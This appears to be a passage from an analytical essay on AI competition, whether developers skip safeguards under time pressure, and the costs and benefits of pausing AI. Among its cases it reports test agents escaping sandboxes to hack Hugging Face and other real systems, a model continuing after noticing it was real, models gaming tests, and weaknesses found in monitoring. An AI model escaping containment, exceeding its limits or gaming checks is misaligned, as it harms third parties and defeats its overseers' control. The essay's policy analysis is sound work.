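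These incentives are probably weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so a careful developer may struggle to charge more for its caution. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. Suppose a safety test costs $50 million, including sales lost to the delay, and prevents $200 million of expected harm. If the company would bear only a fifth of that harm, the test would save it $40 million, so the company would have no financial reason to run the test. If the courts made the company pay for half, the test would save it $100 million.

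Liability is less useful against the disasters in the race models because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Once the damages exceed that amount, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra. Regulators can act before any harm occurs, but they have to know which tests are worth requiring.

Being first may also be worth less than the models assume. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. AI development may also have no finish line. Developers would still want to stay ahead, but losing the lead for a few months would matter much less than if building the first powerful AI decided the race. Askell and colleagues say their paper analyzes more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

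### When competitors can cooperate

Even if each company would rather be careful, it may worry that its rivals won't be. Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, little to lose if others don't cooperate, little to gain from exploiting others' caution, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates.

A made-up example shows how they fit together. Suppose a company earns 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 8 if only the rival is careful, 4 if neither is, and 0 if it is careful alone. If p is the chance that the rival will be careful, caution pays when

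10p > 8p + 4(1 − p)

which means that p must be above two-thirds. Changing one payoff at a time lowers the trust that the company needs:

| Factor | Change in payoff | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 67% |
| Larger shared gain | Both careful: 10 to 12 | 50% |
| Less exposure | Careful alone: 0 to 3 | 33% |
| Less advantage | Only the rival careful: 8 to 6 | 50% |
| Larger shared loss | Neither careful: 4 to 1 | 33% |

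If the company could earn 12 by exploiting a careful rival, and the other payoffs stayed as they were at the start, it would do better by being careless whatever the rival did, so no amount of trust would make it careful. Fines or liability could change that by making carelessness less profitable.

Companies can trust each other more easily if they can check on each other. The players in the experiment saw their rival's choice after every round, but a developer can't easily see how long a competitor spent testing a model or which results it ignored. Askell and colleagues suggest opening more of AI development to oversight, doing joint research, and strengthening incentives to follow safety standards. The finding that information can make a race more dangerous is about rivals' capabilities, whereas companies that want to cooperate mainly need to know about each other's precautions.

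A company might also slow its rivals by slowing down first. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm credibly commits to slower, safer development, the others slow down too, and sometimes all of them end up better off. A promise that the firm could quietly drop would not have this effect. Some firms may therefore want the government to impose the same rules on everyone, which could help explain why AI companies call for regulation while continuing to race.

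No higher authority can enforce such promises between governments, so an agreement has to be worth keeping for both sides. *The IAEA Solution*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes one possible bargain, in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The state that is behind then has something to lose by breaking the agreement, and the leader has less reason to rush. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, whether the bargain can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

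## Have AI developers in a hurry skipped safeguards?

Proving that haste made a developer skip a safeguard requires evidence that the developer had promised the safeguard or normally used it, and that it left the safeguard out to save time, not to save money or because it had changed its mind. Evidence that something went wrong is not enough. The motive is usually the hardest part to establish, because developers rarely blame hurry and the employees who do mostly speak anonymously.

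### OpenAI's testing and its compute pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House they would test their models before release. *The Washington Post* reported a year later that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week, to meet a May 2024 launch date its leaders had already set. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. GPT-4o came out the day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition may well have influenced the date.

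Also in July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned that month and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do, but OpenAI disbanded the team. The team lacked compute rather than time, so this is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about rushed work.

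In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers much less time than before. Some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One of GPT-4's testers said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true for dangers that testers already know how to look for, but a shorter test gives people less chance to discover others.

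### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) keeps that description. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the original version implied Anthropic would have to temporarily stop training more powerful models if models improved faster than safeguards.

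A rewritten version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the pledge with narrower ones. Suppose Anthropic has a dangerous new model and can't yet make it safe enough:

| Situation | Until February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or loses the lead |
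| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
| A close rival lacks strong safeguards | Pause, or use an exception and lower its own safeguards | No duty to delay |

Anthropic's promises to delay now cover only models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in critical fields. The older exception, in a footnote, originally covered only an extreme emergency, but Anthropic broadened it in the second version of its policy, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

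Anthropic linked the change to competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had "not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a race it expected to face. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. He also said that stopping training at Anthropic wouldn't have helped anyone. These statements are stronger evidence of motive than the reports on OpenAI, because they come from the developer rather than from unhappy employees.

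In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed competition, but also a political climate hostile to regulation and the need for safeguards that no company could provide alone. It cited a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that nobody can yet fully protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic also often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the answer was still unclear. This was partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish, so fast progress can weaken a safeguard even if nobody skips it.

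Anthropic was also close to facing a further requirement under the old policy. Once a model could automate a junior researcher's work, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but found it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had, according to its log of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, but the rewrite replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.

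Critics can say that Anthropic abolished a rule shortly before it applied. Williams and Freund offer a kinder explanation. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to pause or adopt very costly safeguards. In both accounts, the pledge would probably not have stopped Anthropic when it mattered.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer commitment. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi wrote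 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they value its new risk reports, which explain why it goes ahead with a model, though Anthropic still largely assesses itself. They also point out that it kept all its existing safeguards. The rewrite therefore withdrew a promise to wait, which could matter a great deal later, but it removed no protections at the time. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

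Loosening a rule can also reduce haste. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, because the shorter deadline encouraged rushed work. But the longer interval lets models change more between tests. At 80,000 Hours' growth rates, effective compute almost doubles in three months and grows about 3.5-fold in six.

### The Hugging Face breach

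In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were supposed to have no access to the internet, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, as well as some of OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
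|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the agents' activity but let the test continue |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, closes some of the gaps and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests and to connect its agents with the breach |
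| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the breach. It had not applied the protections it uses for customers or turned on the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. When it later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

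Testers have a good reason to switch off some protections, because they want to know what a model can do without them. This doesn't explain why monitors were missing, since staff can watch a model without limiting it.

OpenAI blamed the incident on training that had rewarded cheating, tasks that may have been impossible, agents that influenced one another, missing safeguards and a poor response to early warnings. It did not name haste as a cause. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the test, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Someone with more time might have checked which tasks were solvable, although OpenAI wanted a very hard test.

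The handling of the warnings looks more like haste. Staff let a test continue after an alert, and the leaders who responded in July didn't understand what a colleague's team had seen in May. But large organisations also miss warnings when nobody is in a hurry, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether time pressure affected the decision on 27 June. OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, which slows work somewhat.

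OpenAI brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warnings in May and June, which are the most relevant to whether OpenAI was rushing. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

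METR wants independent researchers to look for root causes after such incidents. Their investigations, which could take weeks or months, would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These questions are about models and training, so finding out whether managers were in a hurry would also require schedules, staffing records and interviews.

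### Accidents during safety tests

On 30 July Anthropic reported similar accidents, on a smaller scale. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models reached real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but somebody had wrongly configured the test environment, which an outside company ran. TechFeed attributes the accidents mainly to this mistake and reports that Anthropic had switched off its usual monitoring and misuse detection. One model carried on even after recognising that it had probably reached a real system.

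A configuration mistake could come from haste or just as easily from a misunderstanding between two companies. Anthropic has asked METR to investigate.

Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. So all three companies had accidents while doing the kind of testing that people accuse hurried developers of skipping. A developer that never tested its models' hacking skills would have avoided these accidents but known less about the dangers of releasing the models. The problem at OpenAI and Anthropic was that they ran dangerous tests without adequate containment or monitoring.

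### Pirated books and sexualised images

Consent can be a safeguard too, and Anthropic collected books for training without it. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies in 2021 and 2022. He wrote that it could have bought books but had wanted to avoid what Dario Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". This is unusually direct evidence that a developer broke a rule to save time and trouble. Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of printed books, so a lawful method existed.

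Anthropic argued that the law allowed it to train on the books without permission. Judge William Alsup agreed about the training and about scanning books it had bought, but not about building a permanent library of pirated copies. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement was about 15% of its expenses that year.

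Haste played a smaller part in the case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025 xAI made it easy to edit other people's photographs on the social network X, and users began asking Grok to undress the women and children in them. xAI's rules prohibited pornographic images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

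Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. In January X limited the tool to paying customers and then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. These changes took about three weeks, which suggests that xAI could have made them before launch with a fairly short delay. But Musk may simply have wanted a more permissive product. CNN reported that he had objected to restrictions on Grok for some time and that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left.

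AI developers don't always give in to commercial pressure. From 2024 to 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its models, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

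### When developers waited

Developers have sometimes taken precautions before a model did any harm. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and waited until June to give the public a version with more safeguards.

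The pauses of summer 2026 mostly came after harm. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it intended to release. When it published its account of the breach on 26 August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and it said the extra security work had caused significant cost and delay. The response was partly preventive, because OpenAI was worried about the hacking abilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as well as the breach.

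Anthropic announced on 31 August that, after accidents of its own, it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and stopped external hacking tests. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI again paused training on its latest models in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, is closer to a precaution. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. There is no public report that this model had harmed anyone. But OpenAI had just been through months of incidents, and the Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face breach, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was caution and how much was legal pressure.

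Developers seem more willing to delay a release than to interrupt their own training and testing, perhaps because their rules have mostly covered models that outsiders can use. In January 2025, 18 months before the Hugging Face breach, METR warned that models could be dangerous before public release.

OpenAI's two-week pause did little to slow AGI development. It affected only part of one company's work, and even if the whole field had stopped for two weeks, it would have lost only about as much time as a 5% rise in its funding would save.

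Developers also did not necessarily fix everything while they waited. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### What the safety ratings show

Ratings of developers cover ordinary practice as well as scandals. For its latest index, published in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. These are some of the results:

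| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | D- | F | No |
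| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | – | F | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of very powerful AI. Four companies' overall grades fell and one rose. The grades may slightly overstate the decline because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

The three leading American companies received the best grades, so the grades don't support a simple claim that the fastest developers are the least careful. Those companies also have more money for safety staff. The index rewards openness too, and the five companies that answered the institute's survey received the five highest scores. DeepSeek may take fewer precautions than OpenAI or may just disclose less about them, and the grades don't fully distinguish between these possibilities.

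The grades also depend heavily on reviewers' judgment. Each reviewer could weigh the indicators differently, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute is not neutral about speed, since it organised the 2023 letter that asked developers to pause.

The index is more informative about promises. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits, and that some now made such pledges conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have a durable replacement. Because four competing companies all did this, competition is a more convincing explanation than a problem inside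 one company. They could also have copied one another, which was one of Williams and Freund's worries about Anthropic's rewrite.

The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company ran a wide range of tests. But less than six weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face. The index did recommend that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using models internally before it put them into broad use, not afterwards.

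Bengio and colleagues report both more formal commitments and less reliable testing. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most risk management remained voluntary. Meanwhile, models more often detected when they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests. A developer that tests each new model for as long as the last one may therefore miss more dangers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that work on responsible AI is growing but not keeping up with deployment. If so, developers can fall behind on safety even without cutting safeguards.

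### Why the cases can't settle the question

Nobody has a complete list of AI releases that records how hurried each one was and whether the developer left out a safeguard. Without one, a collection of cases can mislead. Suppose developers made 40 hurried releases and 10 unhurried ones, and left out a safeguard in a fifth of each group. Reporters could find eight lapses in the hurried releases and two in the others, even though haste made no difference.

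Many lapses also stay hidden. Anthropic found its six runs only because it searched more than 141,000, and a company that never looked would appear to have a better record. OpenAI appears often in the early reports partly because many of its employees talked to journalists.

Greater capability could also explain the accidents of 2026, even if developers were as careful as before, because a model from 2023 could not have broken into another company. Comparing releases of similar capability would help show whether haste played a part, particularly where a rival's surprise launch had shortened one developer's schedule but not another's. Developers probably have the necessary records, including planned and actual testing times, but rarely publish them.

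It is even harder to know what slower development would have done. OpenAI found that its monitors would have raised the alarm a day early, but those monitors already existed, and OpenAI could have turned them on without slowing its research. With six more months, OpenAI might have extended the monitors to every test. It might also have used the time to train a model that was better at hacking, then tested it in the same way.

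## Can AI development be both fast and careful?

Slower development gives developers time for safeguards, though they may use it for something else. It also means that people who might have benefited from AGI will die or stay poor while they wait. Dario Amodei now wants developers to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he also writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later.

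### The lives lost to delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, where refusing the operation is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that worked as intended could find treatments for most of what kills them.

His simplest model has two options, building superintelligence now or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If new medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and life expectancy would rise to 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

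(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the right comparison would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and x would have to be below 33%.

A funding boom or a pause changes the launch date of AGI by months or years, rather than deciding whether it is ever launched, so Bostrom also models how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. He finds that launching at once is usually best when the initial risk is low. When it is higher, the best delay is typically less than ten years. Very fast safety research favours an early launch because the risk soon falls, and very slow research does too because waiting hardly reduces it.

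The model probably understates the value of short delays. It uses a constant death rate before superintelligence, set at 2.5% a year so that people have 40 years left on average. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe from, say, 20% to below 18%. But 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At the real death rate, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 20% to below 19.4%.

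A more basic objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and he notes that when he included them in earlier work, he found that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In a comment on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the paper leaves out this perspective and other important factors. The 97% figure is therefore based on a narrow set of considerations, and a government that cared about its citizens' grandchildren would accept far less risk.

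In Bostrom's model, the best strategy under many assumptions is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. This would be both fast and careful, and researchers could spend the pause studying the real system. But pausing would be hard because the leading developers are often only weeks apart, so the one that paused might lose its lead. The Hugging Face breach also showed that a model can do harm before its developer releases it. Bostrom says a badly implemented pause could be worse than none.

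### The wealth lost to delay

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, the economist behind the standard form of the ideas production function, weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with the 2% that Americans have averaged for 150 years. At those rates, starting to use it a year late would leave people 7 or 8% poorer at every later date. But each year that people use the AI, there is a small chance, δ (delta), that it ends humanity.

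If g is the growth rate, Jones finds that people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption. Americans currently value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year. This multiple rises as they get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra purchase. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, they should stop when it reaches ten. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

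| Value of extra consumption | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Falls faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Falls faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should stop using the AI immediately in all three cases.

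Jones says he made up both values of δ, so a small change in a number nobody knows can make a one-in-three risk of human extinction no longer worth taking. The model also gives much more weight to medicine than to money, so the strongest argument for developing AI quickly is that it could prevent deaths. If AI made people live longer, they would be risking years of life to gain years of life, and Jones finds that they might then accept a large risk.

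Jones's simple model also treats the annual risk as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) objected to thinking of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, since developers can change the odds by how they train and test their models. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025, he reported that an error in his code had affected the results, and that the corrected results support a pause under some assumptions.

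### Would a pause only store up compute?

Another argument for speed is that waiting would make later progress more abrupt. If developers stopped training larger models while chip factories kept running, unused compute would build up, which researchers call a hardware overhang. When the pause ended, a developer could jump to a much larger model without studying the sizes in between. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, lists an overhang among the things that could make AI more dangerous. He still thinks delay would tend to make humanity safer overall if the risk from AI is high compared with all other threats to human survival.

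Suppose the pause lasted two years. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, developers would end the pause with about six times as much. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, the first new model could use 56 times the effective compute. At 80,000 Hours' growth rates, that jump equals 19 months of progress (ln 56 / ln 12), so the pause would have delayed AGI by less than five months.

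However, this assumes companies would keep buying chips at the same rate for models they weren't allowed to train. They would probably buy fewer, because better models bring in the revenue and investment that pay for new data centres. Algorithms would also improve more slowly if researchers couldn't test them at larger scales. A sudden, short pause is the worst case, because companies order data centres and power plants years ahead, and those already ordered would still be built. Governments could reduce the jump by limiting how fast training runs grew after the pause.

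Lower investment doesn't create an overhang of unused compute, because fewer chips are made. People who worry about an overhang therefore have reason to oppose an abrupt ban on training, but also to worry about building data centres as fast as possible.

### Paying for safeguards directly

A funder who wants safeguards to be ready in time can fund safety research instead of trying to slow the rest of AI development. Suppose AGI is five years away and the safeguards it needs are seven years away. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey estimated that halving researcher effort would have reduced AI progress by about 30%. If safety research responds to effort in the same way, doubling the effort would make it about 1.4 times as fast, and the safeguards would be ready in about five years without delaying AGI.

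This could be very good value. Jones assumes that Americans will collectively pay about $10 million to prevent one death among them. Reducing everyone's risk of dying by one in 100,000, a change too small for anyone to measure, is therefore worth $100 per person, or about $34 billion for the whole country. That is nearly 5% of what the four largest companies plan to spend on capital investment in 2026.

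It is hard to tell how much developers spend on safety now. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI's risks, but that category is much broader than research. In 2023 OpenAI made an unusually precise pledge of a fifth of its compute, but it reportedly did not meet it.

Money also can't buy every safeguard quickly. New safety researchers take years to train, and many of them need access to models that only frontier developers have. Some tests, such as Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological weapons, are slow even when well funded. OpenAI already had monitors that it had not turned on before the Hugging Face breach, and a research grant would not have changed that.

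Developers could use AI agents for some safety research, so that it sped up along with the rest of AI development. But people would still have to check the results, because an agent can find a change that makes a model pass a safety test without making it safer.

### When safety research speeds up AI

Some people object that safety research can bring AGI closer. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly to deal with goals too complicated to write as rules. OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

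The method then became an important part of ChatGPT, whose success led companies to spend far more on AI. Work that began partly as safety research therefore probably shortened AGI timelines, though it also made models less likely to produce abuse or dangerous instructions.

Safety research can still be worthwhile if it also speeds up AGI. If a project brings safeguards a year closer and AGI three months closer, the safeguards arrive nine months earlier relative to AGI. Funders can also choose projects that are less useful for building better products, such as containing dangerous tests or checking whether a model is hiding something. Even these speed up development somewhat, since a company with reliable monitoring can let more agents work unsupervised. The worst projects in this respect make a model more useful immediately but leave its most serious dangers for later.

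### What pace do researchers want?

In the 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, AI researchers were almost evenly divided over the pace of progress:

| Preferred pace | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

They agreed more about safety, with 70% saying that the field should give safety research a higher priority than it did. Only 35% wanted slower progress. So even if all of those people also wanted more emphasis on safety, about another third of researchers wanted it without any slowdown. (This assumes that similar people answered both questions.)

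Many researchers, then, did not think they had to choose between speed and care. Their views are weak evidence that developers can have both, since people who work on AI have reasons to like fast progress. The survey also took place almost three years before the accidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### Amodei's three steps

They appear to have changed Amodei's. In September 2026 he wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that developers also had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises the three steps he proposed:

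1. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess its models and training.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked development.
3. Democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian states where they can, while recognising how hard it is to check that those states comply.

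The plan is to slow AI development rather than stop it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, describes the plan's aim as giving developers enough time to test and protect their best models before releasing them or using them to train new ones.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that the companies were still launching products in early October, when Anthropic released a cheaper model, OpenAI a new ChatGPT interface and Google an agent for office work. These launches don't show that the companies ignored their own advice, because a cheaper model or a new interface doesn't have to be more capable than what came before. To judge whether they followed it, outsiders would need the companies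 to publish how quickly they were expanding their training runs.

### What outsiders could check

Training compute is probably the easiest thing to limit, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of power. But much of the progress would continue under a limit on compute alone. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 44% as fast as before in logarithmic terms (ln 3 / ln 12), at least until a lack of larger experiments slowed researchers down. An inspector could not detect better algorithms from outside a data centre.

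Evaluators who work inside a company could see much more, including which models it is training, how long it spends testing them and whether its monitors are switched on. A rival would need to know these things before slowing down too.

The evaluators also have to be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article, says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It adds that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. These ties don't show that either evaluator would hide a problem, but a company that can choose and pay its evaluators can also replace them.

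So far the companies' promises are voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House, but it has no legal force. It is mainly about how companies supervise themselves and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press and Forbes reported.

The Justice Department has some power to encourage good supervision of AI. On 3 December it announced guidance for prosecutors judging how well a company controls the AI it builds or uses. The guidance emphasizes monitoring, independent testing and limits on what AI may do without approval. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance is not a new criminal law. It could make careless companies more worried about prosecution, but it doesn't address how fast companies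 should develop AI.

### Could companies legally agree to slow down?

Amodei's second step could be illegal in the United States if companies took it by themselves. The Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement on the pace of development as a plan to limit output or slow innovation. The later National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies only partly.

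AI companies have therefore asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The title refers to a remark by Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

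Officials are more open to cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests using a 2014 government statement as a model, which said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical information about cybersecurity threats. The same reasoning could let AI developers warn each other about a dangerous flaw. But the statement does not necessarily cover agreements about how capable models should be or when companies may release them.

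*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that most of the antitrust experts on its panel opposed an exemption from antitrust law but wanted clearer guidance from the government. One expert cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because it protected public safety. If judges apply that decision to AI, companies that agree to slow development may not be able to defend the agreement by showing that it prevents accidents.

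Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a new lawsuit accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

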